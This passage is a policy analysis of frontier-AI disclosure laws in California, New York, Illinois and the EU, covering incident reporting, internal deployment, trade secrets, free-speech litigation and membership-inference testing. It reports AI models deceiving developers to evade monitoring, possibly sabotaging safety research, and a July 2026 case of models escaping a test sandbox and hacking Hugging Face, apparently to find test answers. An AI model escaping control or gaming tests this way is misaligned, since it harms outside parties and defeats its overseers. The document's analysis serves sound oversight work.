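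Disclosure laws also make voluntary promises harder to abandon. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit focused on AI risks, compared eight companies and listed frameworks for five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Before SB 53, each of the five could have withdrawn or ignored its framework without breaking any law aimed at such documents. Supporters therefore saw the law as a critical first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

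Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay written after SB 53 was signed, argues that the law falls far short, mainly because companies must describe what they are doing but need not prove that it works. SB 53 does not define an adequate assessment, prescribe tests or stop the release of a model that fails them. The essay says such a law "would not have prevented Chernobyl" but would have given the appearance of oversight. It adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels did not end obesity. It attributes the retreat from SB 1047 to politics, since disclosure burdens powerful companies far less than a ban on release would.

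The essay lists three principal obligations: disclosing how developers use existing standards, publishing reports and reporting incidents. It undersells the law by leaving out the duty to comply with the framework, without which the scheme really would be a set of stated intentions. Because of that duty, a company that promises to hold back a dangerous model and then releases it has broken the law.

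The essay also scores SB 53 at 1.75 out of 5, the average of 2 each for governance, safety and accountability and 1 for data stewardship. These scores deserve little weight because the essay lists many requirements under each heading without showing how they add up to a score, and the lowest score is for a subject that California covers in a separate law, AB 2013. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which applied the same principles to SB 53 before it passed, is labeled as the unedited output of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1.

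Few defenders of disclosure would claim that it can solve problems like the 2008 crash or obesity alone. But community groups had to act on the mortgage figures for disclosure to work, and catastrophic risk has no obvious equivalent to those groups. Everyone is at risk, and most people will never read a safety framework. The most likely users with any power are legislators and regulators, so the case for disclosure depends heavily on whether they act on what they read.

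These replies don't answer the essay's central complaint, because the states can do nothing about a weak promise. Ignorance about tests is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no minimum at all. SB 1047 would have banned unreasonable risk, and the EU chapter rules out unacceptable risk, without the legislature having to choose particular biology tests. The usual objection is that words like "unreasonable" leave developers guessing what a court will decide, and give the decision to people who know less about the model than they do. That is a real drawback, but courts regularly apply such words to surgeons and bridge builders, and the disclosed frameworks would give judges some idea of what careful developers do.

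If disclosure is a first step, the next is to decide what a framework should have to achieve, and none of the three laws sets a date for doing so. California's yearly review covers only who falls under the law, not how good their frameworks are. New York's office must report every year from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029, with any changes to the law that they recommend. The states do build on one another's work, as Illinois did when it added audits to California's model in little more than nine months.

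## Covering incidents and models used only inside the company

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and sharing the model mainly for testing or development does not count. This timing suits customers, who are then deciding whether to use the model. But a company may run a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. It could use its most capable model for its own research for a year without publishing anything about it.

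A law can cover that year by requiring reports on fixed dates or after specified events. When reports are due on fixed dates, the regulator notices at once if one is missing, but a model can change a great deal between reports. Reports triggered by events may reach the regulator in time to act. However, the developer first has to notice the event and accept that it qualifies, and a regulator who receives no report can't tell whether anything has happened. The three states use both methods, requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use and prompt reports of critical safety incidents.

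### What counts as an incident

The states define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
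- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour

Only the item on deception covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that could help design a virus, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. That fits poorly with the purpose of the duty, because AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that prompt reports let the government respond when threatening capabilities emerge. Legislators could have included near misses, as Kolt and colleagues proposed, and still spared officials many trivial reports by excluding trivial faults.

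Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the EU's safety chapter requires a developer to report serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure, even if it never releases the model involved.

### When the clock starts

| Law | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
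| New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
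| EU safety chapter | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as how many days it allows. Suppose a developer's software flags odd activity by a model on 1 March. On 4 March, engineers find evidence in the logs that the model may have been deceiving them to avoid monitoring. On 20 March, after an inquiry, a committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

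In Illinois, the report would be due on 7 March. New York's act gives two starting points joined by "or", so the company's lawyers might argue for the later date, 23 March. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* supports the earlier date, because it describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. California does not define "discovering", so the report would be due on 19 March if the engineers' findings count as discovery, and on 4 April if only the committee's conclusion does.

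Some reports will be wrong or incomplete because the deadline is short, but all three states let developers amend them. The first report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

Members of the public, including companies that a model has attacked, can also report incidents. The states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Because incidents are defined narrowly, a report with few of them would be weak evidence that models rarely misbehave.

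### Summaries of internal risk

Internal models can be riskier than the versions customers use. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often give their own staff models without safeguards, such as versions that comply with any request. They may also let a model change code, start training runs or direct other models. If such a model has a hidden fault or pursues the wrong goal, it could damage the company's safety research or the training data for the next model. Customers would then receive a product affected by a model that no one outside the company had examined.

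California therefore requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, and only officials who need the information may see them. They are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. New York has the same default, but a developer there can use a different schedule only if the state's office agrees. Illinois law also mentions its agency's agreement, but it is unclear whether the agency must approve the schedule itself or only later updates.

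The laws require developers to summarise their assessments of internal use, but let them decide in their own safety frameworks how often to make those assessments. If a framework calls for one assessment a year, the company may have nothing new to summarise in the other three quarters. Companies also do not have to give officials test data or describe their methods. Legislators who want a useful report every three months also have to require an up-to-date assessment every three months.

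### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in how these measures treat internal use.

The first is unclear scope. California and New York require frameworks to cover the review of risks before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, which could refer to the number of staff, the amount of computing power or how much the company relies on the results. The federal bill would forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover internal models. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as covering most models that a company uses internally. On their reading, its exemption for scientific research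 would not cover using a model to speed up the development of commercial ones.

The rules also rely on assessments at particular moments, whereas internal models can change every day. Staff may train a model further on the company's own code, give it new tools or connect it to other models. If each day's changes raised the model's success rate on a hacking test by half a percentage point, no single change would look important, but the rate would rise by 30 points in 60 days. The EU requires a new assessment when changes materially undermine the developer's earlier reasoning. This suits gradual change better than a fixed date does, but the developer judges what is material.

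Regulators still cannot know which internal models exist, because no outsider uses them and reports their faults. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would need to know which company to ask. New York's register will list large developers but not the models they run. If a model never reaches the market, Kwon and Casper expect the EU's AI Office to receive mainly the general framework, without the detailed Model Report.

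One proposed remedy is to base duties on what a model does, such as performing work the company relies on or tasks that involve sensitive systems. This would make it harder for a company to avoid a duty by calling everything research, but officials would still depend on the company's description of the work. A threshold based on the computing power used to run a model would be harder to evade, but would also catch harmless models that do a lot of routine work. Regulators could instead require continuous logs and inspect them periodically, if they had staff who could interpret the logs.

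Later legislation has narrowed the gaps only slightly. New York's amendments became law two months after the paper appeared, but Kwon and Casper had already taken them into account. Illinois's later law copies the undefined word "extensively", but will require developers to register every year instead of every two years, as New York does. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will also see unredacted frameworks and examine the company's internal controls. That should give an outsider a better view of internal use, but an annual audit is too infrequent to track a model that changes daily.

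### What developers should disclose

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what developers should include in the reports, which these laws describe only vaguely. Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, testing other models or generating training data, whether or not customers can also use it. Kwon and Casper's definition covers only models that are unavailable outside the company. The broader definition makes sense because a public model can do much more damage when its developer gives it access to the training system.

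The proposed questions concern models' capabilities, what staff use them for, the safeguards, and the company's rules for using them. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four disclosures that they consider especially useful and not too costly:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the capabilities of internal models broadly differ from those of public ones
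- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

An official would learn far more from these than from a statement that the company has assessed the risk. The proportion of changes reviewed needs context, though. A developer that reviews 98% of 50,000 changes leaves 1,000 unreviewed, and those could be spelling corrections or changes to a safety test.

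Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changed significantly. The 90-day deadline would limit how long a developer could avoid reporting by treating each change as minor. They leave defining a significant change to later work, but point to a proposal that would require an update whenever a change invalidated the developer's published safety argument. They would also require developers to report new kinds of privileged work even if that argument still held.

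The public would get a high-level summary, while regulators and trusted outside experts would get the sensitive details. Publishing exact figures for computing power could reveal a company's plans and encourage rivals to speed up their research.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because people can compare developers' published frameworks with later events. This seems optimistic, because outsiders can make that comparison only if they learn of those events, and the companies control most of that information.

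### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI. OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its models were responsible, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent the company on 3 August. After making that connection, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

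The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that none of this triggered a duty under SB 53. The statute's definition may explain why. Accounts of the intrusion mention no deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. That leaves the item on deception, and escaping through a software flaw is not obviously a way of deceiving the developer. California could have argued otherwise, since the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, and the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks among its catastrophic risks. But it would have had to win arguments about both deception and the level of risk to show that OpenAI owed it a report.

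The New York and Illinois laws set shorter deadlines but use the same definition, so they would not have helped even if they had already been in force. No deadline helps much while a developer is unaware of what its model is doing. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report either, because it had not released one of the models and was only testing both. It might have mentioned the intrusion in a summary of internal risk, but perhaps not for three months. The statutes do not define internal use, so a developer could argue that testing a model does not count.

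The EU's broader definition probably fits the intrusion better, and OpenAI has signed the safety chapter. But the European Commission could not investigate or fine developers under these rules until 2 August. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes an association of small technology companies calling Europe's response "silence". Developers report to the AI Office in confidence, so that silence does not show whether OpenAI filed a report.

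The attorneys general, none of them from California, New York or Illinois, relied on consumer-protection and privacy laws instead. They told OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion, earlier incidents, its safety procedures and any warnings from staff, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it had them under control.

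Their letter drew its facts from press reports and company statements, which suggests they had little official information. The request to stop testing involves a trade-off. An unsafe test can harm other people, but a developer that stops testing will know less about what its models can do, so it will have less to disclose.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still being trained or tested. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and would need stronger cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it.

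The proposal addresses the main failure in the July case, which was that OpenAI did not notice what its models were doing. The state will learn what developers find through monitoring only if the law also makes them report it. The proposed definition would still omit some serious events, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety research without touching anyone else's systems. Covering stolen weights would require a separate change to the law.

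Monitoring is also expensive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, warns that the requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepts that they may be necessary. California could reduce the burden by limiting the duty to large frontier developers, but a small company's model can also break into other people's systems.

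California does not appear to have adopted OpenAI's proposal, which the company made ten days before the state's legislative session ended. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, 31 August. In September, Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent AI audits and another that creates a register of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* mentions no amendment to SB 53.

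New York could act sooner because its new office can add reporting requirements without new legislation. Once the law takes effect in January, the office might ask developers to report break-ins that models commit during testing. In California, SB 53 expressly lets the state's office make rules on incidents only to recognise equivalent federal standards.

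## Protecting trade secrets and meeting free-speech objections

Most of the duties described so far make a company reveal information it would rather keep private. In the United States, the company can ask a court to strike down such a law as unconstitutional, as xAI is doing with AB 2013, California's training-data law. The result could affect how much any American state can make developers disclose.

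### What publication destroys

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on experiments and finds that its models improve most when 30% of the training text is computer code, with the best programs repeated four times. If it has to publish this finding on its website, a competitor can copy the method the same day without paying for the experiments.

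A company that publishes a trade secret loses it permanently, because it cannot make its competitors forget. It also gets nothing in return, whereas an inventor who publishes a patent gets a legal monopoly for some years. Winning in court afterwards would not help much, so a company with a real secret has good reason to sue before it publishes.

More detailed disclosures do more damage to trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specifics, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions, which give competitors less to copy. For example, disclosing that "we train on web pages and computer code" would hardly help anyone reproduce the developer's 30% mixture.

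### How the laws handle secrets

The EU template protects trade secrets mainly by requiring less information. For example, developers don't have to name their licensors. The same limits apply to every developer, so nobody has to argue about whether a particular licence is secret. But the limits also let developers withhold facts that competitors may already know and that authors would find useful.

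The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois let each developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes. The laws also keep incident reports and summaries of internal risk confidential. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls such provisions a safety valve that reduces the risk of a successful trade-secret claim but may make the disclosures less informative.

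Companies may claim trade-secret exemptions often. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report on large price increases, and its agency publishes the reports except for trade secrets, which it may publish only if the public interest requires disclosure. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, or more than four per report. By December 2023 the total had passed 10,500, and the agency had not published any of the information claimed as secret. Some of it was no doubt secret, but the figures suggest that giving officials the power to overrule companies has little effect if they never use it.

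AB 2013 has no clause on trade secrets. A developer that considers one of the twelve required items secret can describe it vaguely and hope this is enough, or it can sue. Sokhansanj describes the summaries posted by OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

### Whether California is taking xAI's property

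The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In its complaint, xAI argues that its datasets and the way it uses them are private property, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In its later request to suspend the law, xAI said disclosure would give competitors "a roadmap" to its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

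xAI's best argument is probably the timing of the law. Sokhansanj explains that the US Supreme Court accepts trade secrets as property, and that a taking depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy under the law in force when it developed the information. California passed AB 2013 in 2024 but applied it to systems released since the start of 2022. Developers that chose their data in 2022 therefore had no warning that they would have to describe it, unlike developers choosing data today.

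California argues that the law does not require developers to disclose any trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The general summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic support this argument. If the state accepts them, xAI will probably have to show why its own summary would reveal more than theirs.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims, as it had to do to get the injunction, and complained of its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company that wants to prove a taking has to identify the secret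 it would lose, though it can ask the court to keep that evidence confidential.

The Oregon drug case also helps California. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the manufacturers' claim that publishing their trade secrets in the public interest would always be a taking. One judge reasoned that Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so manufacturers could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, complains that the court in effect denied such claims to any company in a heavily regulized industry. If that reading is right, xAI can reply that hardly anyone regulated AI developers in 2022. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reports that PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case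 and that the court invited the federal government's views in June 2026.

### Whether California is forcing xAI to speak

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and companies have both. When a law makes a company say something, American courts choose among three tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most compelled speech. The state must have a compelling reason for the law and must tailor it narrowly to that reason. Few laws pass.
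- ***Central Hudson***, or intermediate scrutiny, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial public interest and must not go further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer***, named after a case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the easiest to pass. It covers purely factual, uncontroversial information, as long as the duty is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

The choice of test often decides the case, and that choice depends largely on what counts as commercial speech. The usual definition is speech that only proposes a sale. The Ninth Circuit also includes some information about a possible sale, such as a product warning.

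xAI wants strict scrutiny. A page about datasets on a company's website is not an advertisement and offers nothing for sale. xAI also argued that California wanted to expose data it considers biased, and so to influence what the company's models say. And it questioned whether the information would be of any value to consumers. The state replied that facts which help people choose between models are "classic commercial speech", a phrase that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes from its appeal brief.

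Bernal sided with the state on the definition. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he pointed out that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute tries to change what models say. His example was a customer who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. He was inclined to see the required information as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases on misleading advertising.

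The state passed that test only provisionally. Bernal was not convinced that no consumer could use the summaries, but he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had produced evidence. xAI might show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that the law requires more than necessary.

The less California requires a summary to contain, the more easily it can deny that the summary reveals trade secrets, but the harder it is to show that the summary helps anyone. A law that requires too little to achieve its stated aim is therefore harder to defend in court.

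### Whether the law is too vague

xAI's last claim is that developers cannot tell what AB 2013 requires. The law does not define "high-level summary", "dataset" or "data point", and its list of twelve items is a minimum, so a developer cannot be sure that covering all twelve is enough. The statute also mentions data used to "train" a system in one place and data used in its "development" in another.

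Bernal thought the list made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" easily in its own complaint, and that earlier decisions had upheld laws with no list. xAI also asked whether it would have to describe systems it had licensed from others. Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not shown that it had any. He left the difference between "training" and "development" undecided until the court has evidence about how the industry uses the words.

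The vagueness claim is in tension with the property claim, because if nobody knows how much detail the law requires, it is hard to be sure that it requires developers to disclose trade secrets.

### What remains open

Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that Bernal did not declare AB 2013 constitutional. Bernal also did not decide how detailed a summary must be or whether any developer's existing summary complies.

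xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit within two weeks and filed its main brief in May. California answered in July, and groups including the Knight First Amendment Institute filed briefs in support of the law. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosures, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November.

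The court's reasoning may matter more for other AI laws than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could also undermine California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but they might follow it. Even a win for California would leave companies more room to challenge disclosure laws if the court applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*. A ruling that AB 2013 is too vague or takes xAI's trade secrets would probably do less damage to other AI laws than a broad free-speech ruling.

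### How the Ninth Circuit has treated other disclosures

The court has recently considered five kinds of compelled report. The climate and social media rulings are preliminary, so they concern which side is likely to win.

| Law | What companies must report | Commercial speech? | Outcome on free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 587 | How social media companies define and handle hate speech, disinformation and similar content | No | Likely unconstitutional |
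| Oregon drug-price law | Prices, costs, profits and reasons for price increases | Yes | Upheld |
| California SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | Yes | Likely constitutional |
| California SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | No | Likely unconstitutional |
| California SB 261 | Financial risks from climate change and the company's response | No | Likely unconstitutional |

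In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media case, the court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech. But AB 587 also required platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as racism and misinformation. The court treated this as forcing them to give opinions on highly controversial subjects (see the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, 2024). A separate duty to post terms of service stayed in force only because X had not appealed that part, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024).

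*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the climate decision of 9 November 2026, is the closest guide to AI laws because it separates facts from forecasts. The court likened a company's own emissions figures to product warnings for investors. It also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where companies had to report them, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains. California had no comparable evidence for Scope 3 emissions, which companies would have had to get from suppliers or estimate from industry averages.

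SB 261 failed because it required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, along with judgements about how climate change should affect a company's plans. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court thought California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

One of the three judges would have blocked even the reports on a company's own emissions. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he argued that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. A larger panel or the Supreme Court could therefore draw the line between the two kinds of report differently if it takes up the case.

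### Applying the tests to AI disclosures

A dataset summary resembles the emissions figures that the court allowed. The developer reports facts about what it collected and used, and some customers can use those facts to choose a model. Requiring developers to report on other companies is riskier. If a state made developers report what their suppliers' subcontractors pay the people who label data, a court might compare the requirement to Scope 3 reporting, particularly if developers had to guess.

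This reasoning also applies poorly to authors, because they are not buying anything. California has defended AB 2013 as a way to inform consumers. A law whose only stated purpose was to help novelists find out who had copied their books would need a different justification, such as enforcing their existing rights.

Safety frameworks are harder to classify, because one document can mix facts, policies and opinions. Take the developer that tested whether its model helped volunteers plan a virus. It might publish any of these statements:

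- With the model, 35% of volunteers succeeded, compared with 10% without it.
- The company will not release a model that adds more than 20 percentage points unless its safeguards meet a set standard.
- The company considers 20 points an acceptable limit, for stated reasons.
- The model is very unlikely to contribute to a mass killing in the next five years.

The test result is a fact about the developer's own work, like a company's emissions. The release rule is closer to a platform's terms of service. The reasons for the limit are an opinion, and the last statement is the kind of forecast that got SB 261 blocked. SB 53 mostly requires results and policies, but it also requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, which will almost inevitably include forecasts.

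California could cite the Oregon case, where the court upheld a duty to explain price increases. That duty concerned particular products on the market, just as a transparency report concerns a particular model. The argument is weaker for a framework, because a framework covers the whole company.

A court might also doubt that these documents are commercial speech, because the likely victims of a catastrophe are not the developer's customers. The state would have a stronger argument if it treated investors as the audience, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer. However, the court found a similar link too remote for Scope 3 emissions.

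Under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling reason, but showing that the law is narrow enough would be harder. A court that followed the SB 261 decision might suggest that California regulate dangerous models directly, roughly as SB 1047 would have done. The state could reply that officials already know how to measure and limit emissions but have no agreed test for catastrophic AI risk.

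These American tests don't apply in the EU, where developers must explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. A US state that copied this duty and made the explanations public would take a much bigger legal risk than California did with SB 53.

### Information that could help an attacker

Trade secrecy protects the developer from competitors. Some safety information also needs to be kept from people who would use it to do harm. Suppose a developer finds that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 60% in a less common language. Regulators should know this, and so should other developers with similar safeguards. But publishing it before fixing the problem would tell attackers which language to use. Publishing details of how a company protects its model weights carries a similar risk.

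Security is rarely a reason to withhold information about copyrighted training data. Knowing that a developer trained on a particular novel doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A detailed list of websites could help someone plant misleading text where a crawler will find it. That is a reason to delay or limit parts of the list, but the developer can still answer an author's question about her own book.

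Questions about training data occasionally involve security. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a group that supports the law, argues that removing certain material from the data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and that outsiders cannot tell whether developers have removed it. A developer could safely disclose that it filters such material, but a list of the papers it removed would show attackers what to read, so that list should go only to a regulator with the expertise to judge it.

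Trade secrets and security-sensitive details call for different rules. A company can choose to reveal its own trade secrets, but publishing a dangerous detail could harm other people, so the law may have to forbid publication rather than just permit redaction. Once a developer has fixed a security weakness, it can usually publish the finding, and legislators could require it to do so after a set period unless the regulator agrees to an extension. Without a deadline, developers could cite security indefinitely to withhold embarrassing results.

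### Drafting choices and their costs

Legislators can make a disclosure law easier to defend, but usually at some cost to the people who need the information.

Lawmakers can ask for records and test results instead of opinions, which brings the duty closer to the emissions disclosures that the Ninth Circuit allowed. For copyright, authors would lose little information, because they want facts anyway. For catastrophic risk, readers would learn that the model added 25 points in the virus test but not why the company thinks 20 is safe, which an expert would most want to question.

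A state can require companies to file that reasoning confidentially, which keeps trade secrets and dangerous details from the public. A court may also see confidential filing as a narrower demand than publication, but the free-speech problem remains because the company still has to write the report. Confidential filing also leaves journalists and researchers unable to judge the company or the regulator.

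Redaction keeps more information public, but somebody has to check that each redaction is justified. If an official spent half an hour on each of Oregon's 10,500 trade-secret claims, it would take 5,250 hours, or about three years for one person. Regulators could save time by checking a random sample and penalising companies whose claims turn out to be baseless.

Applying a law only to models trained after it passes would remove xAI's best property argument. But it would also exempt the models most likely to have been trained on pirated libraries, before training data drew scrutiny. A compromise is to require less detail about older models, as the EU does.

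A fixed form with defined terms, like the EU template, answers most complaints about vagueness and makes summaries easier to compare. But developers will tend to provide only what the form covers, so the regulator needs the power to revise it.

Legislators should also record who will use each disclosed item and collect evidence that similar disclosures have worked, which helped save the rules on companies' own emissions. But a law designed for customers will tend to give authors less information. Authors may be better served by a procedure like the TRAIN Act's subpoena, which resembles the orders to produce evidence that American courts already make in lawsuits.

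Finally, legislators can put facts and forecasts in separate provisions and state that each should survive if a court strikes down the other. Readers lose no information unless a court intervenes, but such a clause does not guarantee that the remaining provision will survive. SB 253 has one, and the Ninth Circuit still sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the valid emissions rules can stand without Scope 3.

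## Making the disclosures checkable

A disclosure law that survives in court still achieves little if nobody but the developer can tell whether the disclosures are true.

Food labels in the United States show that disclosures can be unreliable even when they are easy to check. Any competent laboratory can measure the vitamins in a food. Yet when the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of the products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to figures in Shen and colleagues. The agency and the Department of Agriculture, which share the work of policing labels, nevertheless abandoned random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Consumers cannot sue under federal law, but competitors can, and the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over claims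 about pomegranate juice.

A rival AI developer would find such a lawsuit much harder to prepare, because it can't buy a sample of a competitor's training data and send it to a laboratory. Shen and colleagues recommend that legislators not require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create a way to check them. Outsiders can test the model, regulators can demand documents, auditors can inspect the company, and employees can report what they know.

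### Testing a model for traces of its training data

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training text, so a tester can run a document through the model and measure how well it predicts the text. As *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) explains, most tests rely on the idea that models predict text better if they were trained on it.

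But some text is easy to predict. A standard rental contract will score well even if the model was never trained on that copy. Better tests therefore run the same document through a reference model, a second model that was not trained on it, and count only the difference between the two scores.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works under unusually good conditions. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated the final stage of the model's training, replacing some of the original data with the chosen documents. The institute's own version of the model, otherwise trained on the same data in the same order, gave them a nearly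 perfect reference that no real author would have.

Training on a document only once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85% of pairs, the document used in training showed the larger rise. That is clear evidence of an effect, but a tester who accuses a developer has to keep false accusations rare. When Banaei and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, it detected only 3.8% of the used ones. A refined version, with a separate threshold for each kind of document, detected 31.4% overall but only 12.5% of scientific papers, the long documents most like a book chapter. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6%.

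The results are worse still when few of the suspected documents were in the data. Suppose a tester screens 100,000 documents, of which the developer used 200. The basic test would correctly flag about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 998 of the others, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

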